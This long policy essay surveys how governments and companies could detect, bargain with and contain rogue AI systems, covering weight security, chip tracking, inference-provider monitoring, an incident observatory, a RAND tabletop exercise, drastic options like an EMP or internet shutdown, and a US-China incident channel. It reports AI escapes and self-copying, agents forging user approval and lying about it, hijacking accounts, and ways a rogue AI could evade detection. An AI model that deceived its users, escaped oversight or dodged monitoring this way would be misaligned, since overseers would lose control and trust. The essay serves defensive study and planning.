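
There is also no authority above both sides to enforce a bargain. Courts can enforce small contracts against humans, and this gives human promises some weight, but a later government could repeal the law that allows this, and other countries might never have adopted it. Courts could punish a law-abiding AI by taking its property or barring it from certain markets, but they would have much less power over one that kept its money in anonymous accounts.

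An AI's promises are even harder to rely on if it has copies. Salib and Goldstein argue that copies with identical goals that can coordinate are one decision-maker. But not all of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If one copy signed an agreement and another attacked a hospital a month later, a government would have to work out whether the signatory had lied, lost control of the others or had nothing to do with the attack. The AI could offer a deposit that it would lose if any copy attacked. This would give the copies a reason to police one another, but only if they all cared about losing the deposit.

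The most serious objection is that a deal might strengthen the AI. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI could use its earnings to grow until it no longer feared or needed humans, and then attack. They would therefore deny AI systems the right to reproduce, improve themselves or keep their activities private, and would require them to record how they used their compute. They still think granting AI systems other rights would reduce the danger overall, because in their model conflict is practically certain without those rights.

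The certainty of war comes from the payoffs they chose, and they concede that other payoffs would produce a different game. War with a small rogue AI population is far from certain, and a contract would give it the income and hardware it needs to grow. The case for trading is much stronger when an AI can already do terrible damage but still needs people.

A government or company could avoid some of these problems by paying one AI to inform on others, rather than trying to make peace with every AI, much as prosecutors offer a lighter sentence to a gang member who testifies. Only a few people would have to agree to the payment, and it could be small if the AI's aims were modest. AI systems plotting together would have no courts to enforce their promises to one another, so each would have some reason to worry that another would talk first. The people paying would still have to judge whether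 the accusation was true, which would be hard if the informer understood the technical evidence far better than they did.

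## What defences could stop a campaign early?

Unlike threats and bargains, defences that deny a rogue AI computers, money, secrecy or easy victims don't depend on what it wants or on whether its copies keep their promises. Companies and governments already use most of these defences against criminals.

It is less clear who would organise these defences against an AI. Generous and colleagues argue that American defence planners overlook this threat because they assume an enemy will be a state or a group of people. Planners also work slowly. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy expects to use the class until late in the century. That schedule makes sense only if planners can roughly foresee an enemy's future technology. Generous and colleagues doubt that they still can. At the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, for example,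 scientists would have needed until the 2070s to predict protein structures as accurately as the AI system AlphaFold already does.

The paper recommends preparing for a rogue AI with monitoring, more secrecy about defences, and trained teams whose equipment is already in place. The monitoring would include a computer with no network connection, used to study rogue AI in realistic conditions. All three measures would need legislation. The paper makes a good case that there is a gap in defences, but it doesn't offer much of a plan for filling it. It says little about what the teams would do, and one of its main recommendations is a large computing facility for national laboratories like the one that employs its authors.

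### Denying refuge and supplies

An AI company can make its weights hard to steal by limiting which employees can reach them, vetting those employees and watching for large transfers of data. Advocates of nonproliferation, who want governments to control AI much as they control the ingredients of nuclear weapons, think companies could stop terrorists and disloyal employees from stealing weights. They don't expect companies to stop the best foreign intelligence services, because the necessary measures would take years and drive away many of the foreign researchers the companies rely on. A model trying to escape would be difficult to stop, since it would start inside the company, like a disloyal employee, and might hack as well as some intelligence officers.

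Defenders can slow the copying of a model's weights by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them, and the delay is longer for larger models. At one megabyte per second, copying a ten-terabyte model would take about 116 days, while copying the 119-gigabyte Qwen model would take only 33 hours. A company that serves millions of customers has to send out data much faster than that, so it would need to keep the weights on machines with a separate, slower connection.

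One mistake could permanently undo the work of securing a model's weights, because nobody can recall a file that has spread. Bollinger and colleagues report that in March 2026 Anthropic accidentally left information about Claude Mythos Preview in an unsecured data store, weeks before it announced the model. The leak did not include the weights, but it shows how ordinary such a mistake can be. Securing weights also does not help when developers publish them on purpose. Nonproliferation advocates want an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. Generous and colleagues point out that the United States cannot control what other countries release.

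Chips are easier to track than files. Under the nonproliferation proposals, sellers would need a licence for each advanced chip, owners would report when they moved or resold one, and inspectors would check that the chips were at their recorded locations. A chip can also calculate its own location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by timing signals to several known points. It could stop working unless an authority regularly renewed its permission to run, which would be a serious problem for a hidden data centre.

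These controls would not detect an AI that rented a licensed chip in a licensed building, because the chip would be in its authorised location. They would also miss many processors already in use. Manufacturers could add some of the features to these through software updates, but the owner of a hidden site would have no reason to install them.

Cloud companies would therefore have to check their customers as well as their chips. To prevent money laundering, banks already ask for proof of identity, look into where money comes from and report suspicious accounts. A cloud company could do the same before renting out powerful processors. METR did not expect basic identity checks to stop a capable AI, which could use stolen documents or pay a person to open the account. A rule that covered only very large customers would miss an AI that rented two processors at a time from each of fifty companies.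 An AI could also look for the company with the weakest checks, much as Mythos 5 found an email provider that didn't ask for a phone number. Stricter checks would still make each new account slower and more expensive to open, which matters to a population of AI copies that has to pay rent on its processors every day.

The last checkpoint in this group is the inference provider. The best models need clusters of expensive processors, and only a few companies run these at scale. An agent could keep its files and tools on a cheap server and use a model run by one of these companies, but it would then have to contact the company at every step. The provider can see the account, the payments and often the requests, although some providers let business customers turn off logging of their requests and the responses. Someone watching the network from outside can see only that a machine keeps connecting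 to the provider.

A cybersecurity director interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues called monitoring traffic to inference providers "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". The researchers themselves rate its feasibility as only medium. Huge numbers of legitimate programs make the same connections, so a rogue agent would stand out only if it connected on an unusual scale or at unusual times.

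Providers already act against abuse of their own services, as Anthropic did when it closed the accounts of the GTG-1002 hackers. But an agent that spread its requests across several providers would look like a small customer to each of them, and Bollinger and colleagues found no institution that combines the different kinds of evidence. One interviewee thought it "deeply unlikely" that companies would share such data voluntarily and saw regulation as the only realistic answer.

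This kind of monitoring can't detect a model running on the AI's own hardware, because the model sends no requests to a provider and receives no bill. Some interviewees were not very worried about this. A software engineer said that models running on consumer computers costing less than $5,000 were "really not that smart", and expected rising memory prices to push people towards the big providers. But a rogue AI could use more powerful hardware. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that copied itself from Canada to India needed only one data-centre processor. Providers would also be unable to detect a stolen frontier model running on its own cluster.

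Safeguards are also easier to remove from downloaded models. In a 2025 analysis cited by Bollinger and colleagues, 8,608 modified models on Hugging Face complied with 80 per cent of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2 per cent for the originals. Monitoring providers is therefore most useful against agents that use a provider's model, which are also the easiest to cut off. It would still force other rogue AIs to choose between running a weaker model and using a site that is harder to hide.

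### Detecting early signs

Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the escapes of summer 2026, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do. The main attempt to detect one from outside the companies is the Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK AI Security Institute funds. It relies on the screenshots people often post when an AI does something alarming.

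*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the Observatory collected about 3.4 million posts from the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. A cheap AI model discarded the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 183,420. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored these from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming, which the researchers define as covertly pursuing goals that an AI's users or developers do not share. Behaviour that was only covert, or only against the user's wishes, could also count. Just 895 posts scored 5 or more, and removing duplicates left 698 incidents.

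In one incident, a coding agent wrote itself a message approving the release of a website, released the site, and then claimed that the user had sent the message. In another, an agent that had lost access to a chat service took over another agent's account to keep posting. Most incidents were less clear. Of the 698, 516 received the lowest qualifying score, which allows for partial evidence, minor misbehaviour or some doubt about credibility. Only 30 scored 7 or more, and none scored 9.

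Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Some of this increase must come from people using AI more and complaining about it more. Over the same period, posts that passed the first filter rose 1.7-fold, and posts that combined AI with any negative reaction rose 1.3-fold. If reporting of real incidents also grew 1.7-fold, a rise of about 2.9-fold (4.9 ÷ 1.7) remains unexplained.

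Wider use of agents could explain that remainder, even if models did not become more inclined to scheme. The comparison covers complaints about AI in general, while many of the incidents involve agents that can delete files or publish code. OpenClaw, free software for running a personal AI agent, came out in November 2025, and several models better suited to this kind of work followed. If the use of agents roughly tripled in those five months, incidents could have tripled without any agent becoming less reliable. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, because they don't know how many sessions passed without trouble.

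Incidents have not risen steadily since then. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June. The Observatory had already counted 319 in the month to 12 March, so July may not be the record that The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high as researchers warn* (2026) says it is. If the Observatory's method stayed the same and July's total was not far above 300, incidents roughly halved between March and June, then rose again. According to Arab48's *تزايد حوادث فقدان السيطرة على أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), the share of incidents in the more serious categories has also grown, although most still did little damage. In one recent case, an OpenClaw agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class to make room for its user.

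The Observatory's method has a bigger limitation as a defence: it relies on users noticing what an AI did and posting about it, and a rogue AI has no users. The Observatory can show that ordinary models are developing behaviours that would be dangerous in a rogue one, but the first report of an actual escape would more likely come from a victim or the developer.

The Observatory wants the British government to make companies report serious incidents, and its senior policy manager has urged them to disclose near misses too. Arab48 cites reports that OpenAI staff had noticed signs of trouble in advanced agents weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and companies could pass on warnings like this through such reporting. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think an emergency response might need the information within hours or even minutes, but the European Union's AI Act gives companies between 2 and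 15 days to report a serious incident.

Bollinger and colleagues looked beyond transcripts and ranked twelve traces that an AI outside human control might leave. The table groups them by how reliably an analyst could spot each trace (feasibility) and how much it would reveal (value).

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that users post; work far more thorough or sophisticated than the task needs | High | High |
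| Traffic to inference providers; plausible explanations that hide what a system is really doing | Medium | High |
| Unexpected outside connections or copies | Low, but high if regulators can get the data | High |
| Purchasing and budget records; public code and leaked passwords; databases of AI incidents | High | Medium |
| Suppliers' security records; recurring habits in how agents set up servers; decisions no person would make | Medium | Medium |
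| Activity that never pauses | Medium | Low, because an AI can easily imitate human hours |

These ratings are informed guesses. Bollinger and colleagues drew on only four of their 14 interviews for the chapter on infrastructure and three for the chapter on behaviour, and they had no confirmed case to test the ratings against. The high rating for excessive thoroughness therefore depends on what a few people expect such an AI to do.

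Another interviewee, a security engineer, said that years of trying to flag unusual computer behaviour automatically had "never really succeeded", and that human-written descriptions of known attackers' habits had worked better. Defenders need past cases to write such descriptions, and the incidents of 2026 provide some. They could easily collect more by recording whether an attack involved AI. One interviewee said the staff who protect company networks don't usually do this, because it makes no difference to stopping the attack.

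### Denying effect

An AI that has found computers and stayed hidden still has to do enough harm to change what its opponents do. Faster software repair would make that harder. But even when AI finds a flaw and writes the repair, somebody has to check that it works, and the owner of every affected machine has to install it. One of Bollinger and colleagues' interviewees said programmers increasingly keep AI-modified code out of public projects because they don't trust it enough to put their names on it. Skipping the check is risky, as the 2025 outage at Amazon's cloud business showed.

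Publishing a patch also reveals the flaw to attackers, so the organisations that install it last are in more danger than before. A cloud company can probably follow the NCSC's advice to deal with flaws within hours, but a hospital with a scanner whose manufacturer no longer supports its software may have to disconnect it.

Power and water companies can limit the damage from a break-in by staying able to run their equipment by hand, as Ukrainian engineers did in 2015. This takes staff who know where the switches are and can get to them, and a company that has automated its sites and cut its field crews may no longer have such people. Manual backups cost money every year in wages, drills and spare parts. Most of the benefit goes to customers, so regulators would probably have to require companies to keep these backups. Generous and colleagues note a long-standing reluctance to pay for protection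 against threats that may never materialise. Manual operation also won't replace a transformer that an attacker has destroyed.

Companies that make DNA to order are a useful checkpoint against biological weapons because they can verify customers' identities and compare orders with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms. An AI could try to get round this by splitting an order among several companies, hijacking a real laboratory's account or designing a sequence that resembles none of those sequences. Screening works much better if every company does it and they tell one another about suspicious orders. It has an advantage over most computer defences because an AI can't make the DNA itself and has to get it from someone. If screening fails, the fallback is something like the civil defence that Generous and colleagues describe, with rapid countermeasures spread around the country.

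Verified communication channels would protect people against forged messages. Before paying a large invoice, a company can call the supplier on a number it already has. Officials can sign orders with cryptographic keys, and two governments can agree in advance how to confirm that a message is real. These measures would make it harder for an AI to earn money from email fraud or to make one state's actions look like another's.

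The Observatory's cases suggest that organisations should also require approval for an agent's actions to come through a channel the agent can't write to. Eastern Eye reports that some systems imitated their users' writing style to give themselves permission to act. Approval given by pressing a button on a separate device would be much harder to fake. People can still approve actions carelessly, however secure the channel. Bollinger and colleagues cite reports that military officers approved an AI system's choice of targets in as little as twenty seconds, without examining how the system had chosen them.

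### The price of watching

False alarms would be a problem for almost any system that searches for rogue AIs, because rogue AIs are presumably very rare. Suppose, for illustration, that cloud and inference companies have ten million customers, ten of which are rogue agents, and that a detector catches all ten but wrongly flags one in a thousand ordinary customers. It would produce about 10,000 false alarms and ten real ones. Cutting off everyone it flagged would interrupt thousands of businesses, and analysts who had to check each alarm by hand would soon be tempted to dismiss alarms without investigating. Hoaxes would add to their work. Bollinger and colleagues mention a social network that its owners marketed as only for AI agents, where people apparently ran or directed many of the accounts.

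Surveillance is a more lasting drawback. People tell AI models about their health, their businesses and their politics, so a government that could read requests to every inference provider would learn a great deal about its citizens. It would learn much less from payment records and traffic volume, but these are also weaker evidence of a campaign. As a compromise, providers could search their own records and hand over an account's contents only with a court's permission, though this would slow the investigation of an opponent that can act within hours.

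Publishing detection methods helps defenders, but it also helps anyone trying to avoid detection. Generous and colleagues warn that developers now train AI models on the methods people use to catch malicious behaviour. They compare this to giving an adversary "our war plans". Bollinger and colleagues published their general framework but recommend sharing the finer details only with restricted groups of specialists. Restricting those details, however, excludes the small organisations and independent researchers whose help they want, and makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes.

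Whoever runs these defences would also gain power over other people. A government that could switch off chips remotely or close a company's cloud accounts might use that power against a political opponent or a foreign competitor. AI companies that did the monitoring would have a conflict of interest, since they would be deciding which of their own customers and products look dangerous. An independent monitoring body could become a target for spies, or for an AI trying to find out what the body had learned about it.

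Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitoring network that would be independent of any one government and take no money from AI companies. They estimate that it would need about $50 million over its first two or three years, mostly from charitable foundations, with a limit on how much any one funder or region could contribute. The network would have no legal power to demand information or shut anything down. This would make it less dangerous if the wrong people took control of it, but it also couldn't force cloud companies to hand over the records most likely to reveal a rogue AI.

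## What could states do once an AI has spread?

If early defences failed, governments would face copies of the AI running on machines in many countries, often without the owners' knowledge. No state has dealt with this before. The evidence about what a state could do comes from a tabletop exercise, one researcher's analysis of some drastic technical options, and an unfinished agreement between the United States and China.

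### An attack with no known author

The exercise belongs to the same RAND series as Viral Uplift. *Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of it over two months, starting in spring 2025. The players acted as the president's most senior security advisers, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

In the first turn, an unknown party has attacked cyber-physical systems across the United States. These are machines and installations controlled by networked computers, including self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world.

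The second turn takes place a week later. The government has confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and started taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

In every run, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's role |
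|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, before the agents spread further | Essential partner |

The first and last responses are incompatible, because a government can hardly mobilise against China while asking it to help close down networks. A wrong guess in the first turn could therefore rule out the right response in the second.

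Officials could be wrong to act against the most likely suspect even when they are 70 per cent sure it is responsible. Suppose that mobilising against China would do 10 units of harm if China were innocent, because it might start a war, and that cooperating with China would do 3 if China were the attacker, because it would give an enemy time. If the probability that China did it is p, the expected harm is 10 × (1 − p) from mobilising and 3 × p from cooperating. Mobilising is better only if p is above 10/13, or about 77 per cent. These numbers are invented, and someone who worried more about losing Taiwan would set a lower threshold.

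Attribution might be harder in reality than in the game, where the players got a definite answer after a week. OpenAI also took about a week to recognise its own agents after the attack on Hugging Face, even though it had their records. The agents in the game left no false clues, whereas a real AI might try to make its attack look like China's work. Some governments would probably doubt the explanation long after others had accepted it.

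Players also wanted to know whether the attack was deliberate and whether more attacks were coming. Uncertainty about further attacks made them favour more aggressive and preventive measures, even disruptive ones.

### What the players could and couldn't do

Some actions made sense whoever was to blame. Smith and colleagues list three of these "no-regret" responses:

- strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems
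- isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised
- planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

Isolating data centres is "no-regret" only if officials choose the right ones, since hospitals and banks use them too. The players didn't know which systems were most at risk, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. That list is too broad to help an official decide which pumping station to disconnect first.

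The players also doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown. It would need to know which machines were in use and get help from the companies that made and ran them, some of which were foreign. A hijacked robot might ignore a shutdown command, so some players wanted physical switches built into the machines. In two runs, players worried about what such switches would mean for security and civil rights.

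The government also lacked people who could quickly analyse an unfamiliar AI. Players wanted to capture and study a version of the model, but noted that most of the expertise was in private companies. They wanted ways to deter other states from exploiting the chaos. They also wanted to strike back at the AI, with ideas ranging from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

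Players in one run pointed out that the AI had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials would need a separate, secure way to coordinate their response. In two runs, players discussed what to tell the public but disagreed about what people should do. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

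Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the AI in the second turn. Their view reflects the scenario more than real AI systems, because RAND wrote it so that the AI had already spread everywhere. The exercise can't show how likely that is. Nobody played the AI or the Chinese government, so the players never found out whether their plans would have worked.

The groups were also small, and each run lasted only two hours and required no preparation. The participant table adds up to 50 people, 17 of them current or former government officials or staff and 33 of them analysts. In one run, nine of the 12 participants were junior analysts. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs. An exercise like this is better at revealing missing information and tools than at predicting what a president would do. Still, attribution dominated all four runs,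 even though the groups were so different.

### An electromagnetic pulse

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines more drastic measures that the United States could take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. Vermeer, who also co-wrote the account of the exercise, imagines an AI that is about to cause a catastrophe and, unlike today's systems, could survive without human maintenance. He excludes threats, persuasion and local measures such as cutting power to a data centre.

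The first option is to explode nuclear warheads in space. Each explosion would create an electromagnetic pulse, which induces sudden high voltages in wires and circuits on the ground. The pulse peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and possibly destroy the components connected to it.

Few places would receive the pulse at that strength. A warhead has to explode less than about 100 kilometres up to produce it, and only about 100,000 square kilometres would then get more than three-quarters of the maximum. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States at this level would take 50 to 100 explosions. In his global example, the attacker needs to hit a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres:

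15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions.

They would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one.

Even then, the AI's computers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field to a tenth, which would leave about 50 volts across the same antenna. Large data centres may be particularly well shielded. Long power lines pick up much more of the energy, so the pulse might do more damage to the electricity grid than to the processors. An AI with its own generators could then keep running while homes and hospitals lost power.

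The other nuclear powers would see the United States launching warheads and have little reason to believe that an AI was the target. Unless the United States had convinced them beforehand, they might retaliate with their own. Vermeer concludes that an electromagnetic pulse may not be a viable option. If officials knew where the AI was running, they could cut off the electricity there instead, which would do less damage.

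### Switching off the internet

A government might shut down the internet to try to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considers three ways to do this, which the government could combine.

| Method | How it would work | Main obstacle | What the AI might still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing routes | The largest network companies stop telling other networks how to reach them | Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and automatic systems might reverse the change | Routes through smaller or private networks |
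| Closing the root name servers | Computers lose the top level of the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses | Twelve organisations run the servers, nine of them American, and saved copies would keep many lookups working for about a day | The numerical addresses themselves |
| Cutting physical connections | Workers disconnect undersea cables and the exchange points where networks meet | There are more than 1,500 exchange points and over 600 active or planned cables | Satellites, private cables and connections within countries |

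The directory of website names is probably the easiest target, because the other three operators are all in friendly countries (Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan). But people depend on it much more than a capable AI would. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would be more thorough and would probably disrupt most internet traffic, though no government could cut every connection.

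A partial shutdown could also slow the spread of large models while leaving existing copies able to coordinate. A large model could take months to copy over a slow surviving link, but a short message would take a fraction of a second.

Shutting down the internet would make people suffer badly, because banks, emergency services, traffic systems, armed forces and the computers that control infrastructure all depend on it. A shutdown would only contain the AI, so officials would still have to find and remove the remaining copies, and they would have to do it without the internet.

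A few hundred AI copies that run on rented servers and fund themselves through email fraud would be much more vulnerable to an internet shutdown, because it would cut them off from both their victims and their suppliers. But a group that small would hardly justify shutting down the internet.

### Sending AI after AI

Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AI programs against the rogue AI. One kind, which he calls "digital vermin", would break into the same computers, multiply and use up processing time on pointless calculations. This would leave less compute for the rogue AI, but also for the computers' owners. The programs would need to adapt faster than the rogue AI could remove them. Ideally they would include a way to switch them all off after the crisis, although the rogue AI might find and use it first.

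The other kind, "hunter/killer AI", would track down the rogue's copies and delete them. It would need enough independence to beat an opponent that kept changing its methods, but it would also need to stay under human control. Vermeer suspects these two requirements may be incompatible. The hunters would have one big advantage in computing power, since their owners could give them whole data centres to run on while the rogue scavenged for processors.

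He considers AI tools the most promising of the three options, though still highly speculative. The incidents of 2026 are a reason for caution. A hunter that attacked the wrong target, as Claude Opus 4.7 did, could delete a hospital's software, and it would be acting on thousands of machines without their owners' consent.

Vermeer suggests combining the options, starting with AI tools, then shutting down the internet, and using an electromagnetic pulse only as a last resort. But the later measures could undo the earlier ones. The tools could not easily reach new machines after a shutdown, and a pulse might damage the power supply to the data centres they ran on. A government would have to decide early which measures it was willing to give up.

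A rogue AI might still be stoppable, even though these three options are weak. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards* that even a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than people, would be limited by computation, information theory and physics. It would still need processors and electricity. That makes the local measures Vermeer left out more useful against a small rogue population, if investigators can find the machines. The companies and institutes behind the 2026 incidents could stop their agents once they noticed the problem, because they controlled the computers.

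### When the response does more harm than the attack

Governments fighting insurgents have often lost support by overreacting, as Spain did in the Basque Country and France in Algeria. Against a rogue AI, the greater danger is that a government would destroy its own means of fighting. Vermeer argues that an electromagnetic pulse must harm the AI's ability to achieve its aims more than it harms people's ability to survive and keep responding. An AI with backups and shielded robots might recover from a pulse sooner than a country left without electricity.

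Harsh methods have sometimes defeated guerrillas. In the Murid War, the Russians cut down the forests that sheltered their enemies, but they did not live in those forests themselves. A government that shut down the internet to deny an AI shelter would also be cutting off its own hospitals, banks and soldiers, which depend on it.

Fear of another attack might lead a government to overreact. In the exercise, it made players more willing to accept disruption, and a real government would also face pressure from frightened voters.

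Waiting has risks too, and these depend on how quickly the AI is growing. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum post, describes an AI that flees its developer because it considers designing a more capable successor too risky, since it can't be sure the successor would share its goals. Against such an AI, governments could probably start with reversible measures, such as isolating one data centre, and see what happened. The same approach would be much more dangerous against an AI that was improving every week. Officials might not know which kind they were facing, but the number of new sites and the sophistication of the attacks would give them some clues.

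### Planning before the crisis

Players in the exercise wanted plans for targeted shutdowns, communicating with the public, and working with other countries to be ready before an emergency, along with rules for fighting an opponent that exists mostly in computer networks. In every run, some players also wanted a plan for continuing AI research during an attack, because they expected to need AI for defence.

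Vermeer also favours planning ahead. If governments and companies had already agreed what to do, each could act quickly in its own area, and the United States would have less reason to attempt something drastic alone. Such an agreement would have to settle who could order a private data centre to disconnect, how much evidence the order required, and who would pay if the order was a mistake. Governments and companies would also need to rehearse turning everything back on.

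Officials rarely choose which crises they face. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, point out that the September 2001 attacks upset George W. Bush's plan to reduce America's commitments abroad, and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine upset the Biden administration's hopes for stable relations with Moscow. They want the government to plan for an AI crisis before it happens. A plan written now might misjudge what a future AI could do, but telephone lists, legal powers and practice at running equipment by hand would be useful in many emergencies.

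Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience and risk management should be core elements of a country's effort to compete in AI, because a country that can absorb AI failures can benefit from the technology for longer.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply similar reasoning to rivalry between states. They are concerned about a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. They think the race is dangerous because each country expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They draw on how the superpowers stabilised their nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. One example is the missile submarine, which could survive a surprise attack and so gave its owner less reason to strike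 first.

Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down. The aim is to avoid disaster and keep its options open. They wrote it with hostile states in mind, but resilience would also help against a rogue AI. A country that could withstand the first attack would have more time to find out who was responsible, and wouldn't have to mobilise against China without knowing whether China was behind it.

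The same resilience could help the AI, though. The internet shutdown Vermeer considers fails largely because the network has so many spare connections, and an AI running in a well-protected network of data centres would also benefit from the data centres' backup power. Resilience would favour the defenders only if they could also isolate parts of the system.

### A line between Washington and Beijing

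In all four runs, the players wanted to be able to talk to China about a rogue AI, ideally through a channel both sides had already used. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident notification system to Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng*. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping held a summit within days.

The two governments then announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a separate series of talks on the risks and benefits of AI. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical, though the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. VietNamNet noted that neither government had said what counts as an incident or which agency would use the channel.

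Analysts disagree about what should trigger a message. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold could give earlier warning but would produce many more messages, most of them about minor break-ins.

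Triolo also points out that each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. If the July attack had hit a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face, Washington would have had nothing to tell Beijing until OpenAI recognised its own agents. Chinese officials would have seen American software attacking one of their companies and might well have assumed that someone had ordered the attack.

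Even a message sent promptly would need some proof that a rogue AI was responsible, because a government that had ordered the attack would also blame a rogue AI. The sender could share the agent's records or help the other side trace the copies, but this might reveal commercial or military secrets. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

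Regular contact could make such messages easier to believe. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. Officials who had already exchanged reports about small incidents would at least know whom to call and what a normal report looked like.

The channel was still mostly a plan two months later. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to create a direct line to alert each other to serious incidents, and that he expected them to compare methods of testing advanced models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the line or what would happen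 after an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Trump announced the next day that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that AI should not authorise major military actions on its own. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check this. The agreement might stop a government's own systems from starting a war after a misleading attack, but it would not restrain an AI that nobody controlled.

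By late November, neither government appeared to have announced that the incident channel was working. The Straits Times expected Trump and Xi to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.
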